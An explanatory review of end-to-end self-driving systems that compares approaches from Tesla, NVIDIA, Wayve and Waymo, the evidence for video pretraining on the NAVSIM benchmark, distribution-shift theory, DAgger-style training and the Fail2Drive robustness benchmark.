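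With so much input, the network can easily learn the wrong reason for an action. If branches often happened to be moving when drivers braked, it might learn to brake for moving branches, much as a pathology classifier can learn to recognise a hospital instead of a disease. Tesla's main remedy is to collect rare and varied examples from its customers' cars. According to Elluswamy, some of the selection software looks for particular situations, and some compares the model's predictions with what happened. A large mismatch marks a recording as useful without anyone having to label it.

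Elluswamy argues for a single network on the grounds that people cannot write down all the value judgements in driving. In one of his videos, a car crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle when the road ahead is clear. A programmer would have to specify how bad it is to drive through a puddle compared with using the wrong lane, for every depth of water and every view of the road. The network learned this trade-off from examples. In another video, a car ahead spins away from the Tesla's lane, and the Tesla starts braking before the other car hits a barrier and bounces back. Tesla chose these videos, so they show what the system can do but not how often it fails.

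The network can also detect vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, reconstruct the scene in 3D and produce explanations in words. Engineers use these outputs to find out why a decision went wrong. The outputs need their own training targets, so an end-to-end system may still use labels. Elluswamy said that only the control actions matter for driving itself.

### NVIDIA's reasoning model and Wayve's driver

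NVIDIA develops its Alpamayo models for other companies to adapt. The latest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million written explanations of driving decisions, according to NVIDIA (2026). It runs in data centres and is used to train smaller models that run in cars. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with these smaller models around the end of 2026 or early 2027, so there is no record yet of how the approach performs in customers' cars.

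*Alpamayo-R1* explains how the first version plans. It outputs a written reason and a path of 64 points, one every tenth of a second. For each point, it predicts an acceleration *a* and a curvature κ, which measures how tightly the path bends. The car's speed *v* and heading θ (in radians) then follow:

new v = v + 0.1a

new θ = θ + 0.1κv + 0.005κa

At 10 metres per second, with a = −2 and κ = 0.02, the speed falls to 9.8 metres per second and the car turns by 0.0198 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. Planning with acceleration and curvature produces a path that a car can follow, whereas 64 freely chosen positions might include sudden jumps. During training, the 128 numbers become tokens, and the loss is the cross-entropy used for text. When the model is in use, a separate network generates the path more quickly.

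The recorded path shows the model how to drive, but not why the driver made each decision, so NVIDIA uses labels for the reasons. An annotator first watches two seconds of video and marks anything that could explain the next decision, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The annotator then watches the following six seconds and records what the driver did. An annotator who saw all the video at once might attribute braking to a pedestrian who had not yet come into view, and the model would learn to explain decisions using information that was not available when they were made.

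People wrote or verified about a tenth of these explanations, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the rest. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the model-written explanations and found that GPT-5's grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time. Using GPT-5 for both jobs could hide mistakes it makes consistently, so the comparison with human grades matters.

Reinforcement learning then rewards good explanations, good paths and agreement between the two. Without the reward for agreement, the model could write that it will yield and then drive on. In NVIDIA's closed-loop simulations, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only a path, and had 25% fewer close encounters. A general-purpose model can still do better at reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes. On one test of this, NVIDIA lists a score of 0.502 for GPT-5.5 and 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super.

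Wayve, a British company, also builds an end-to-end system. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that the company wants one model that can quickly adapt to different vehicles and applications, rather than a separate network for each. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes GAIA, a video generator that Wayve developed to cover near-collisions and other events that are too rare or dangerous to record. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reported that the third version was available for testing driving systems.

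### The dispute over single networks, lidar and maps

Waymo argues that a network that goes straight from pixels to steering is too hard to understand and check. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that strict standards would favour Waymo, which has more than 15 years of testing behind it. Tesla has an equally clear interest in the opposite conclusion, since it has already sold many cars without lidar.

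Like Tesla, Waymo sends training errors back through its whole model, and Tesla's network can also output objects and road edges. Waymo's software uses such outputs to check the path while the car is driving, whereas Elluswamy presents Tesla's mainly as an aid to debugging and to choosing the right action. NVIDIA combines the approaches by running an end-to-end system alongside a conventional safety system, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*.

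Waymo argues that each type of sensor supplies something the others lack. Lidar measures shape and distance directly. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means that an object is 30 metres away. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Cameras are needed to read signs and the colours of traffic lights, so adding lidar would not help if an image encoder no longer distinguished red from green.

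How much the extra sensors improve safety depends on how often they fail at the same time as the cameras. Suppose the cameras and the lidar each miss one object in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same object once in a million times. If a tenth of the cameras' misses happen in weather that makes the lidar miss the object too, both miss it about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. Waymo told Axios that its models perceived the surroundings far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed. This is the right kind of comparison, but Axios gives no figures. But extra sensors raise the price of every car, and Elluswamy says Tesla wants self-driving to be affordable worldwide. His evidence that cameras are enough includes a video of a Tesla driving through dense fog.

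The dispute over maps is about high-definition maps, which record lanes, kerbs and signals in far more detail than a navigation map. Waymo uses them as an additional input that helps in poor visibility and leaves more computing power for whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. But making and updating them takes work in every new city. Wayve claims, in an announcement published by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, that its system drove in more than 500 cities without fine-tuning for any of them. That is evidence that one model can handle many road layouts, but driving without a human is a harder test, and Wayve's first robotaxi service was still at the planning stage.

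Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates could show which service is safer, but not whether lidar, maps or network design made the difference, because the services differ in all three and in where they operate. To isolate the effect of lidar, researchers would have to test the same system with and without it on the same roads, retraining the system each time to make the best use of the available sensors.

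## Does pretraining on unlabelled video make a car drive better?

In most published comparisons, a driving model plans better if its encoder has first trained on unlabelled video. The gain is usually largest when the model has few recorded drives to learn from. Nearly all of this evidence comes from research benchmarks, not from cars in service, and much less of it covers cities absent from the training data.

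A fair comparison changes only the encoder and keeps the planner, driving data and training schedule fixed. Few studies do this fully. The new encoder is often also larger than the old one, or trained on more video, and either difference could explain a better score.

### The NAVSIM score

Most of these studies use NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes from recorded drives. The planner receives camera images and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In version 1, each scene gets the score

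score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it causes any other collision. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. EP is the car's progress as a share of the progress it could safely have made. TTC is 1 if the car always stays at least a set time away from a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

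A safe, comfortable path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.92. A path with full progress and a near miss scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12, or 0.58, and one that leaves the road scores 0. Researchers average the scores over all scenes and multiply the average by 100. Version 2 also multiplies by scores for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and adds a weighted score for lane keeping.

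The other road users never react to the car, and small errors have little time to build up in four seconds. The scores are also far from what a driverless car would need. One of the better planners below has an average DAC of 96.2, so it leaves the drivable area in 3.8% of scenes. At that rate a car would leave the road about once every two minutes, although NAVSIM's scenes are harder than ordinary driving.

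Scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same version of the benchmark. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one model at 88.0 before a correction to the benchmark's code and at 91.7 after it. That 3.7-point difference is larger than many of the gains researchers attribute to a new encoder.

### Comparing encoders with the same planner

*Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connected several encoders to the same simple planner, which learned only from the recorded paths of human drivers. Its own encoder was V-JEPA 2, the video model described earlier, trained further on 330 hours of front-camera driving video.

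| Encoder | Learned from | NAVSIM v1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Labelled images | 76.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 76.1 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 83.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | General video | 86.1 |
| Drive-JEPA | General video, then driving video | 89.0 |

The last four encoders are in the same size class, so size cannot explain the 10-point gap between DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2. The gap may still overstate the advantage of video. Two other encoders, including a masked autoencoder, failed to train in this set-up, which suggests that the shared settings did not suit every encoder. Wang and colleagues also ran each test only once.

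Extra pretraining on driving video added another 2.9 points with the simple planner, but only 0.3 with a stronger, more elaborate one. On NAVSIM v2, the elaborate planner scored 85.8 with V-JEPA 2 and 86.1 with the version that had seen extra driving video. These scores come from single runs, so the difference could be chance. The elaborate planner also learned from simulated collisions and road boundaries, which may have taught it some of what the simple planner had to get from the encoder.

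*Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Strong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pretraining helps when driving data is scarce. The researchers pretrained a model, LFG, on about 2 million samples of YouTube driving video. It learned to take three frames and predict the 3D shape of the scene, the camera's movement, the type of object at each pixel and which objects were moving, both for those frames and for the next three. They then froze LFG and several other encoders, and trained a planner of the same design on top of each with 1%, 10% or all of NAVSIM's training data.

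| Frozen encoder | 1% of data | 10% of data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGeo | 61.5 | 65.6 | 74.6 |
| PPGeo, retrained on LFG's video | 59.8 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| DINOv3 | 60.0 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| π³ | 56.2 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| LFG | 66.3 | 81.4 | 85.2 |

LFG scored as well with a tenth of the data as DINOv3 did with all of it. PPGeo uses an older method to learn geometry from video. Retraining it on LFG's video closed only a small part of its gap with LFG, so the video alone does not explain LFG's lead. But PPGeo is also a much smaller network, and the comparison does not show how much of the lead comes from LFG's training method and how much from its size.

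Strong and colleagues call LFG "label-free" because nobody labelled its videos. But its training targets came from other models, and the one that identified roads, vehicles and pedestrians had learned from labelled street scenes. When the researchers removed the targets for object types and motion, LFG's score with 10% of the data fell from 81.4 to 77.1, slightly below that of π³, the geometry model LFG started from. So some of LFG's advantage depends on labels that people drew for an earlier model.

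Doubling the amount of pretraining video raised LFG's score from 66.3 to 76.6 with 1% of the driving data, but lowered it from 85.2 to 84.8 with all the driving data. In this test, more unlabelled video partly made up for missing driving data, but made little difference when the planner had the full set.

### Pretraining, model size or extra data?

*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, an October 2026 preprint by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, separates the effect of pretraining from that of model size unusually well. They kept the planner's own encoder and added a training loss that pulled the planner's internal features towards those of a large frozen vision model given the same images. They then discarded the vision model, so the finished planner was no larger or slower than before.

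A control run repeated the training with a vision model whose weights were still random. If the extra loss helped only by making training more stable, the random model should have helped too.

| Planner | NAVSIM v2 score without the extra loss | With a pretrained vision model | With a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 83.6 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | 84.5 | 91.9 | not tested |
| Rap* | 72.8 | 83.7 | 71.1 |

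This is good evidence that the knowledge from pretraining matters. For Rap*, it helped as much as a larger network. Replacing the planner's encoder with DINOv3 gave a score of 83.8, but increased the planner's size from 69 million to 351 million parameters and its time per plan from 20 to 65 milliseconds.

The vision model in the table, DVGT, specialises in the geometry of street scenes, so these scores support pretraining in general more than pretraining without labels. DINOv3, which did learn without labels, was an even better target for Rap* and raised its score to 84.9.

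A higher overall score does not always mean fewer collisions. DiffusionDrive's collision score stayed at 98.2, and its largest improvement was in progress along the route, from 87.5 to 98.2. Rap* improved its collision score from 91.6 to 97.1 and left the drivable area in 3.1% of scenes instead of 11.2%.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar control on a smaller part of the network. They placed a projector, a small network that compresses the encoder's output, between the DINOv3 encoder and a simple planner. The system scored 80.2 on NAVSIM v2 when the projector started planner training with random weights, and 85.4 when it had first learned to predict future representations of driving video. Both systems were the same size and used the same encoder. However, the pretrained projector had an additional round of training, so some or all of the gain may come from longer training rather than from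 the prediction task.

*DriveZero* (2026) uses a pretrained encoder, frozen except for small trainable adapters, and trains its planner on paths from another driving model, DriveRL, instead of paths from human drivers. One version also adds 237,000 unusual simulated scenes. If that version outperforms a planner that imitates people, the encoder, the new paths and the extra scenes could each have contributed. To measure the encoder's contribution, researchers would have to replace only the encoder.

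### Do better visual features always help?

Pretrained features improved the overall score of all three planners that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the gain depended on the vision model. Rap*'s scores ranged from 79.4 to 84.9, while TransFuser's ranged only from 88.8 to 89.3. Unlike Rap*, TransFuser also learns from labels that mark road users and parts of the road. When the researchers removed these labels, TransFuser's best score barely changed, to 89.1, but its worst fell by 2.4 points to 86.4, so the labels mainly made up for a poor choice of vision model.

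An encoder that is good at recognising objects can lack something the planner needs. Rap* already used DINOv3 as its encoder, but making the encoder's features more like those of VGGT, a model trained for 3D geometry, raised Rap*'s score from 83.8 to 86.3.

Much of the detail in a good encoder's output may also be unnecessary for planning. Zhu and colleagues' projector cut the number of DINOv3's patch representations 16-fold and the length of each 4-fold, leaving one number for every 64. They tested it in a model that predicts the result of each of 256 possible paths and picks the one that ends closest to a goal. On 100 test scenes, the compressed model scored 76.6 and took 0.8 seconds per scene. A similar model that used every patch scored 74.2 and took 101 seconds.

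The 2.4-point difference means little with only 100 scenes, but the compression did not ruin planning. The goal in this test was the actual camera image from four seconds later, which a real car could not have. *DriveZero* also compresses each camera's features, to 16 vectors, before planning. Richer patch features may therefore improve a segmentation score without changing the car's path.

### Directing the training towards road users

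Small objects contribute little to an average training loss, as the earlier calculation with a distant pedestrian showed. Lang, Braun and Valada (2026), in *Mask What Matters*, tried to correct this in V-JEPA4A, a version of V-JEPA for driving. Their program compares neighbouring frames, allows for the car's own movement and treats the patches that still differ as foreground. It then hides 30% of the foreground patches and enough of the others to hide 60% of all patches. If a tenth of the patches are foreground, it hides about 63% of the others. The encoder therefore usually receives part of a moving cyclist from which to predict the rest.

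The cleanest comparison uses the same network and the same driving video, about 220 hours, and changes only the choice of hidden patches:

| Test with a frozen encoder | Random masking | Motion-based masking |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: times the system confused one road user with another | 10,047 | 9,134 |
| Segmentation score on Cityscapes | 48.4 | 64.6 |
| Depth error on KITTI, in metres | 6.90 | 4.52 |

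The reduction in tracking errors is 9%. The 25% in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the best V-JEPA4A model, which also learned from DINOv3, with the original V-JEPA, which trained on general video and used smaller images. Model size explains little, since a larger encoder trained the same way had a lower depth error but did worse at segmentation and slightly worse at tracking.

These tests measure perception. In a test closer to driving, Lang and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, which judged proposed paths and predicted the car's own. Motion-based masking raised accuracy from 31.7% to 62.4% on whether a path would run a red light, and reduced the error in the predicted path after four seconds from 1.30 to 1.02 metres. But accuracy on whether a path would stay on the drivable area fell from 58.6% to 54.0%. The method is also likely to be weak at detecting pedestrians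 who stand still at the kerb, because they produce little motion and may count as background.

### Driving in a city absent from training

A model's high score may partly reflect training on video from the same streets and cameras as the test. Drive-JEPA's pretraining video included OpenScene, the collection on which NAVSIM is based, and Lang and colleagues pretrained on several of the collections that they used for testing, though they held back the test recordings. To find out whether pretraining helps in a new place, researchers have to keep a whole city out of both pretraining and planner training, then compare scores there with scores in the training cities. If one encoder scores 88 in the training cities and 78 in the new city, and another scores 85 and 82, researchers who test only in the training cities would choose the encoder that does worse in the new one.

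Naeinian, Hamza, Zhu and Choromanska address this question directly in *Zero-shot cross-city generalization in end-to-end autonomous driving* (2026), which compares self-supervised with supervised representations. Zhu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that self-supervised pretraining improves end-to-end driving, but give no score for an unfamiliar city. The teams share two members, so the citation is not independent support.

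*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), a July preprint on JEPA models that learn to predict driving scenes without labels, makes the stronger claim that variety of places matters more than the amount of video. This is plausible, since even many hours of video from one city can lack conditions that are common elsewhere, such as snow if the city is Phoenix. A convincing test would compare, for example, 100 hours from one city with 10 hours from each of ten cities, and then vary the hours while keeping the cities the same. It would need many cities, because with two or three, one unusual city could decide the result. Even a positive result would be weak evidence about safety unless better scene prediction also led to better paths for the car.

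Changes outside the encoder can also help in a new city. *RoCA* (2025) adds a probabilistic module to an existing planner during training. On the nuScenes driving data, this reduced one planner's average path error from 0.91 to 0.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.39% to 0.24%. In a separate test, *RoCA* reports that a planner trained in one city and driven in another without adaptation did better with the module than without it. A cross-city comparison of encoders therefore has to keep the rest of the training the same.

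Zhang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on encoders. They tested their NAVSIM-trained planners, without further training, in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from other driving datasets and lets surrounding vehicles react. The cameras and many of the streets are different, but some cities may be the same, since NAVSIM and one of HUGSIM's sources both include Boston and Singapore. HUGSIM's score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with safety and comfort. Pretrained features raised it from 22.1 to 24.8 for TransFuser, from 22.2 to 28.6 for DiffusionDrive and from 7.3 to 10.3 for Rap*.

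In the hardest group of scenes, TransFuser's score fell from 10.9 to 9.9 and Rap*'s stayed at 2.3. DiffusionDrive, the best of the three, completed an average of 43.3% of each route with pretrained features, up from 37.6% without them.

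## What happens when the road differs from the training data?

A driving model usually does worse on roads that differ from its training data, but how much worse depends on what has changed. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift and distinguish three kinds. In the formulas below, x is a camera picture, y is the right answer for it, and p(y | x) is the probability of that answer given the picture.

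Covariate shift changes the pictures but not the right answers:

p_new(x) ≠ p_old(x), while p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x)

Snow is an example. The street looks different, but a pedestrian in the snow is still a pedestrian.

Label shift changes how common each answer is, but not what each kind of object looks like:

p_new(y) ≠ p_old(y), while p_new(x | y) = p_old(x | y)

The road can differ from the training data when a car moves to a city with many more cyclists. Suppose a certain blurred shape appears in 50% of pictures of cyclists and 5% of pictures of other road users. If 2% of road users in the first city are cyclists, the shape is a cyclist 17% of the time. If 30% are cyclists in the second city, it is a cyclist 81% of the time. A model trained in the first city would therefore greatly underestimate the probability that the shape is a cyclist in the second.

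Concept shift changes the right answer for the same picture:

p_new(y | x) ≠ p_old(y | x)

In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping if the way is clear. In New York City, they must normally wait for green. More video from a city that allows the turn cannot teach a model New York's rule, and the model also needs information about which city it is in. In practice, moving to a new city usually involves all three kinds of shift.

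### A guarantee that is rarely usable

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new place. It applies to yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian:

error in the new place ≤ error in the old place + ½ × divergence + λ

In symbols, this is ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ, where h is the model, S the old place (the "source") and T the new one (the "target"). λ is the lowest sum of the errors in the two places that any single model of the same type could achieve.

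Any two models disagree on some share of the pictures from each place. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two shares, across all possible pairs of models. If one pair disagrees on 5% of dry pictures and 45% of snowy ones, and no other pair has a larger difference, the divergence is 0.8. The bound adds half of this to the error on dry roads and λ. With an error of 0.02 on dry roads and a λ of 0.03, the error in snow is at most 0.02 + 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.45.

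The proof compares the model with the one that does best across dry roads and snow combined. In the snow, the model can be wrong only where it disagrees with this best model or where the best model is wrong. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ × divergence higher in the snow than on dry roads. On dry roads, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three limits gives the formula.

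The term λ also covers concept shift. Suppose 20% of the pictures from each of two cities show a car waiting to turn right on red, and the correct answer is "go" in one city and "wait" in the other. Any model that is given only the picture gets each of these pictures wrong in one of the cities, so λ is at least 0.2. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for covariate shift and concept shift, which is called posterior drift there.

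The bound is rarely useful for a deep network. Calculating λ requires labels from the new place, which the developer usually lacks. Deep networks are also so flexible that some pair of them will probably disagree on nearly every snowy picture and almost no dry ones. Half the divergence is then close to 1, which is already the highest possible error rate. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence without labels, by training a classifier to tell pictures from the two places apart, but finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most types of model.

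Estimating the divergence from a limited number of pictures adds another term:

4 × √[(2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled pictures from each place, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of pictures that models of this type can label in every possible way. If d and m are both one million, this term alone is about 21.5. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 80 billion pictures from each place.

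### Accuracy on familiar and shifted pictures

Experiments on image classifiers have found a much more regular pattern than this theory requires. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and tested them on pictures similar to the training data and on pictures that differed from it. When they plotted each model's accuracy on one set against its accuracy on the other, the points usually fell close to a straight line.

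The line appears after a rescaling called the probit, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If a shift lowers every model by 0.5 on this scale, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar pictures gets 78% on shifted ones, a model with 95% gets 87%, and a model with 99% gets 97%. All three lose accuracy, but their order stays the same.

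The table gives the line's R² for some of the shifts. An R² of 1 would mean that every model lay exactly on the line.

| Familiar pictures | Shifted pictures | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | The same categories from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
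| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

In tests on several of these datasets, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more pictures of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others on the wildlife pictures, but the same line on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images.

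Accuracy on familiar data is a good guide to accuracy after some shifts and almost useless for others. In one test on breast cancer slides, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable. Strongly altering the training pictures reduced the spread but did not remove it. A developer cannot tell whether familiar accuracy is a good guide to a particular shift without labelled data from the new place.

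CLIP, OpenAI's encoder trained on pictures and captions, does much better on shifted versions of ImageNet than earlier models that are equally accurate on ImageNet itself. The captions, the contrastive loss, and the number and variety of its training pictures could each explain this. Alex Fang and colleagues tested these explanations separately in 2022 and found that the variety of the pictures accounted for most of the advantage.

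The 2025 comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, described earlier, is consistent with this. ViT-22B, which learned from labelled images, was the most accurate of the four encoders on ImageNet but the least accurate on ObjectNet. DINOv3, which learned without captions, did better on ObjectNet, so captions are not necessary for this kind of robustness. But the encoders differ in size and training method as well as data, so the comparison can't show that varied data was the cause.

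### Why driving errors build up

A planner's mistakes can take the car into situations missing from its training data, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can harm a planner that copies recorded driving.

Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the recorded driver met, the planner chooses the wrong action with an average probability of ε. Until its first mistake, the planner has done exactly what the driver would have done, so it has met the same situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the planner's error rate in the driver's situations at that step. After the mistake, the car may be somewhere the driver never went, and every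 remaining step could cost 1. There are at most T of these steps, so

extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε

At five decisions a second, 200 steps take 40 seconds. With an error rate of 0.001, the extra loss over those steps can be as high as 200² × 0.001 = 40. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2.

The limit of 40 can be reached. A planner that makes all its mistakes on the first step, where it is wrong 20% of the time, still has an average error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps. If it never recovers from a mistake, its expected cost is 20% of 200, or 40. With mistakes spread evenly over the drive, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 20. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites a formula for a task in which each prediction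 depends on the one before. It gives about 17.7 mistakes for these numbers.

This is a worst case, and many driving mistakes are easy to correct. A car that drifts 20 centimetres to the left can usually steer back. Knowing how the system responds to each action can also help. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that, with this knowledge, the loss need only grow with T to the power 1.5 instead of T². But their result depends on the number of possible situations, and the number of possible camera pictures is enormous.

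### Training on the planner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a planner on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the planner drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

The planner now learns what to do after its own mistakes. Apart from a constant, the guaranteed limit on the extra cost becomes u × T × ε, where ε is the error rate in situations the planner itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 5 and ε is 0.001, the limit over 200 steps is about 1 instead of 40. If even an expert could not recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

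Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, using a very simple controller that steered from a picture of 25 × 19 pixels. Extra laps by the human expert did not help ordinary imitation, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the controller trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

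DAgger is harder to use on public roads because it requires letting a faulty planner drive. Researchers therefore run it in simulators such as CARLA, a widely used open-source program. The expert in the simulator is usually another program with "privileged" information, such as the exact position of every car.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), an August preprint from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, applies the idea to SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives with one front camera. Collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failures on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of short routes, but its training data contained few near-collisions.

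Zhong and colleagues first found that the usual expert was a poor teacher in an emergency. In roughly 30% of the situations shortly before a crash, the expert's own plan would still have ended in a collision, often because it braked along a fixed path when the car needed to swerve. They made three changes:

- The expert also considers paths to one side and, at junctions, lower speeds instead of a full stop. A short simulation checks whether each option avoids the collision.
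- The expert takes over close to the last moment at which one of these options would still work, so SimLingo learns from situations that are dangerous but recoverable.
- The expert's plans use only road users within SimLingo's field of view. Otherwise, SimLingo would have to learn to brake for cars that its camera cannot detect.

After training on about 51,000 new samples mixed with the original data, the model completed 73.5% of Bench2Drive routes successfully, compared with 67.3% for the published SimLingo. On Longest6 v2, which has routes about ten times as long, its driving score rose from 22 to 44 out of 100. The theory of compounding errors would predict this larger gain on long routes, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

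A more conventional version of DAgger, with the usual expert, reached only 66.7% on Bench2Drive. That expert had a higher success rate than the modified one (92.3% compared with 81.8%), so learning from a better driver does not always give better results. Leaving out the moments before each takeover reduced the new method's success rate to 68.0%. Zhong and colleagues also replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one, so the published SimLingo is not an exact baseline, although they report that the change made little difference in early tests.

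### Fail2Drive and the picture of a road

Training on a planner's own mistakes covers more situations, but some will still be missing. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) introduced a benchmark for these. It has 100 pairs of CARLA routes, averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair uses a situation from standard CARLA, and the other changes a single feature of it, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal. The location and traffic stay the same, so a difference in the results can be attributed to the change.

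The changes fall into 17 types, none of which the models may use in training. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and one rule-based expert, and averaged three runs of each:

| Driving system | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
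| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Privileged information | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%. A model's success on familiar routes only roughly predicted its success on changed ones. TCP and UniAD ranked lowest on both sets of routes, but SimLingo dropped from second among the learned models to fourth. SimLingo is built on a vision-language model, so broad pretraining alone did not prevent a large fall.

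Gerstenecker and colleagues examined which changes most reduced the performance of the four best learned models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They measured performance as the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that penalises traffic violations. This combined score fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 33.6% when it had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when the situation called for behaviour that was rare or absent in the training data. The models did best when the right response was to ignore something, such as roadworks on the other side of the road.

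In one test of new behaviour, a large wall blocks the road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds for it to disappear. In four of the five versions, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. All four models got a combined score of 0, compared with about 100 on the matching empty road. SimLingo planned a path along the photographed road and identified a vehicle in the photograph. When the wall was not disguised as a road, SimLingo tried to change lanes and crashed. TransFuser++ did not stop either, although it has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it.

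Less contrived changes also caused many failures. When a few pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases. Its written explanations often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there, probably because it had learned in training to follow vehicles but not people on foot. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, whose shapes are less like a pedestrian's.

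### Why better perception is not enough

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so fog or a poor encoder cannot make it misplace an obstacle. It still had the largest relative fall in success. At one set of roadworks, its combined score was 100 with the usual traffic cones and 0 when only the large warning sign remained. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked lane. It also swerved round a mailbox that was on the centre line but not in its way, probably because a cone might have stood there.

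TransFuser++ had a similar problem on a completely blocked road. It detected a vehicle across its path but planned to continue at full speed. Better perception would not have prevented that crash, because the mistake was in planning. In other tests, perception did fail, and TransFuser++ drove into large obstacles that it had not marked as objects, even though they were plainly visible in its lidar data.

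PlanT 2.0 received accurate but incomplete information. Its input is a short list of objects, which may describe an unfamiliar object poorly. The result shows that exact positions are not enough, but a fuller description of the scene might have helped.

The rule-based expert lost only 1.8%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules specifically to handle the new situations, so this result does not show that hand-written rules cope better with the unexpected. The expert's success shows that the routes are drivable, so impossible tasks do not explain the learned models' failures.

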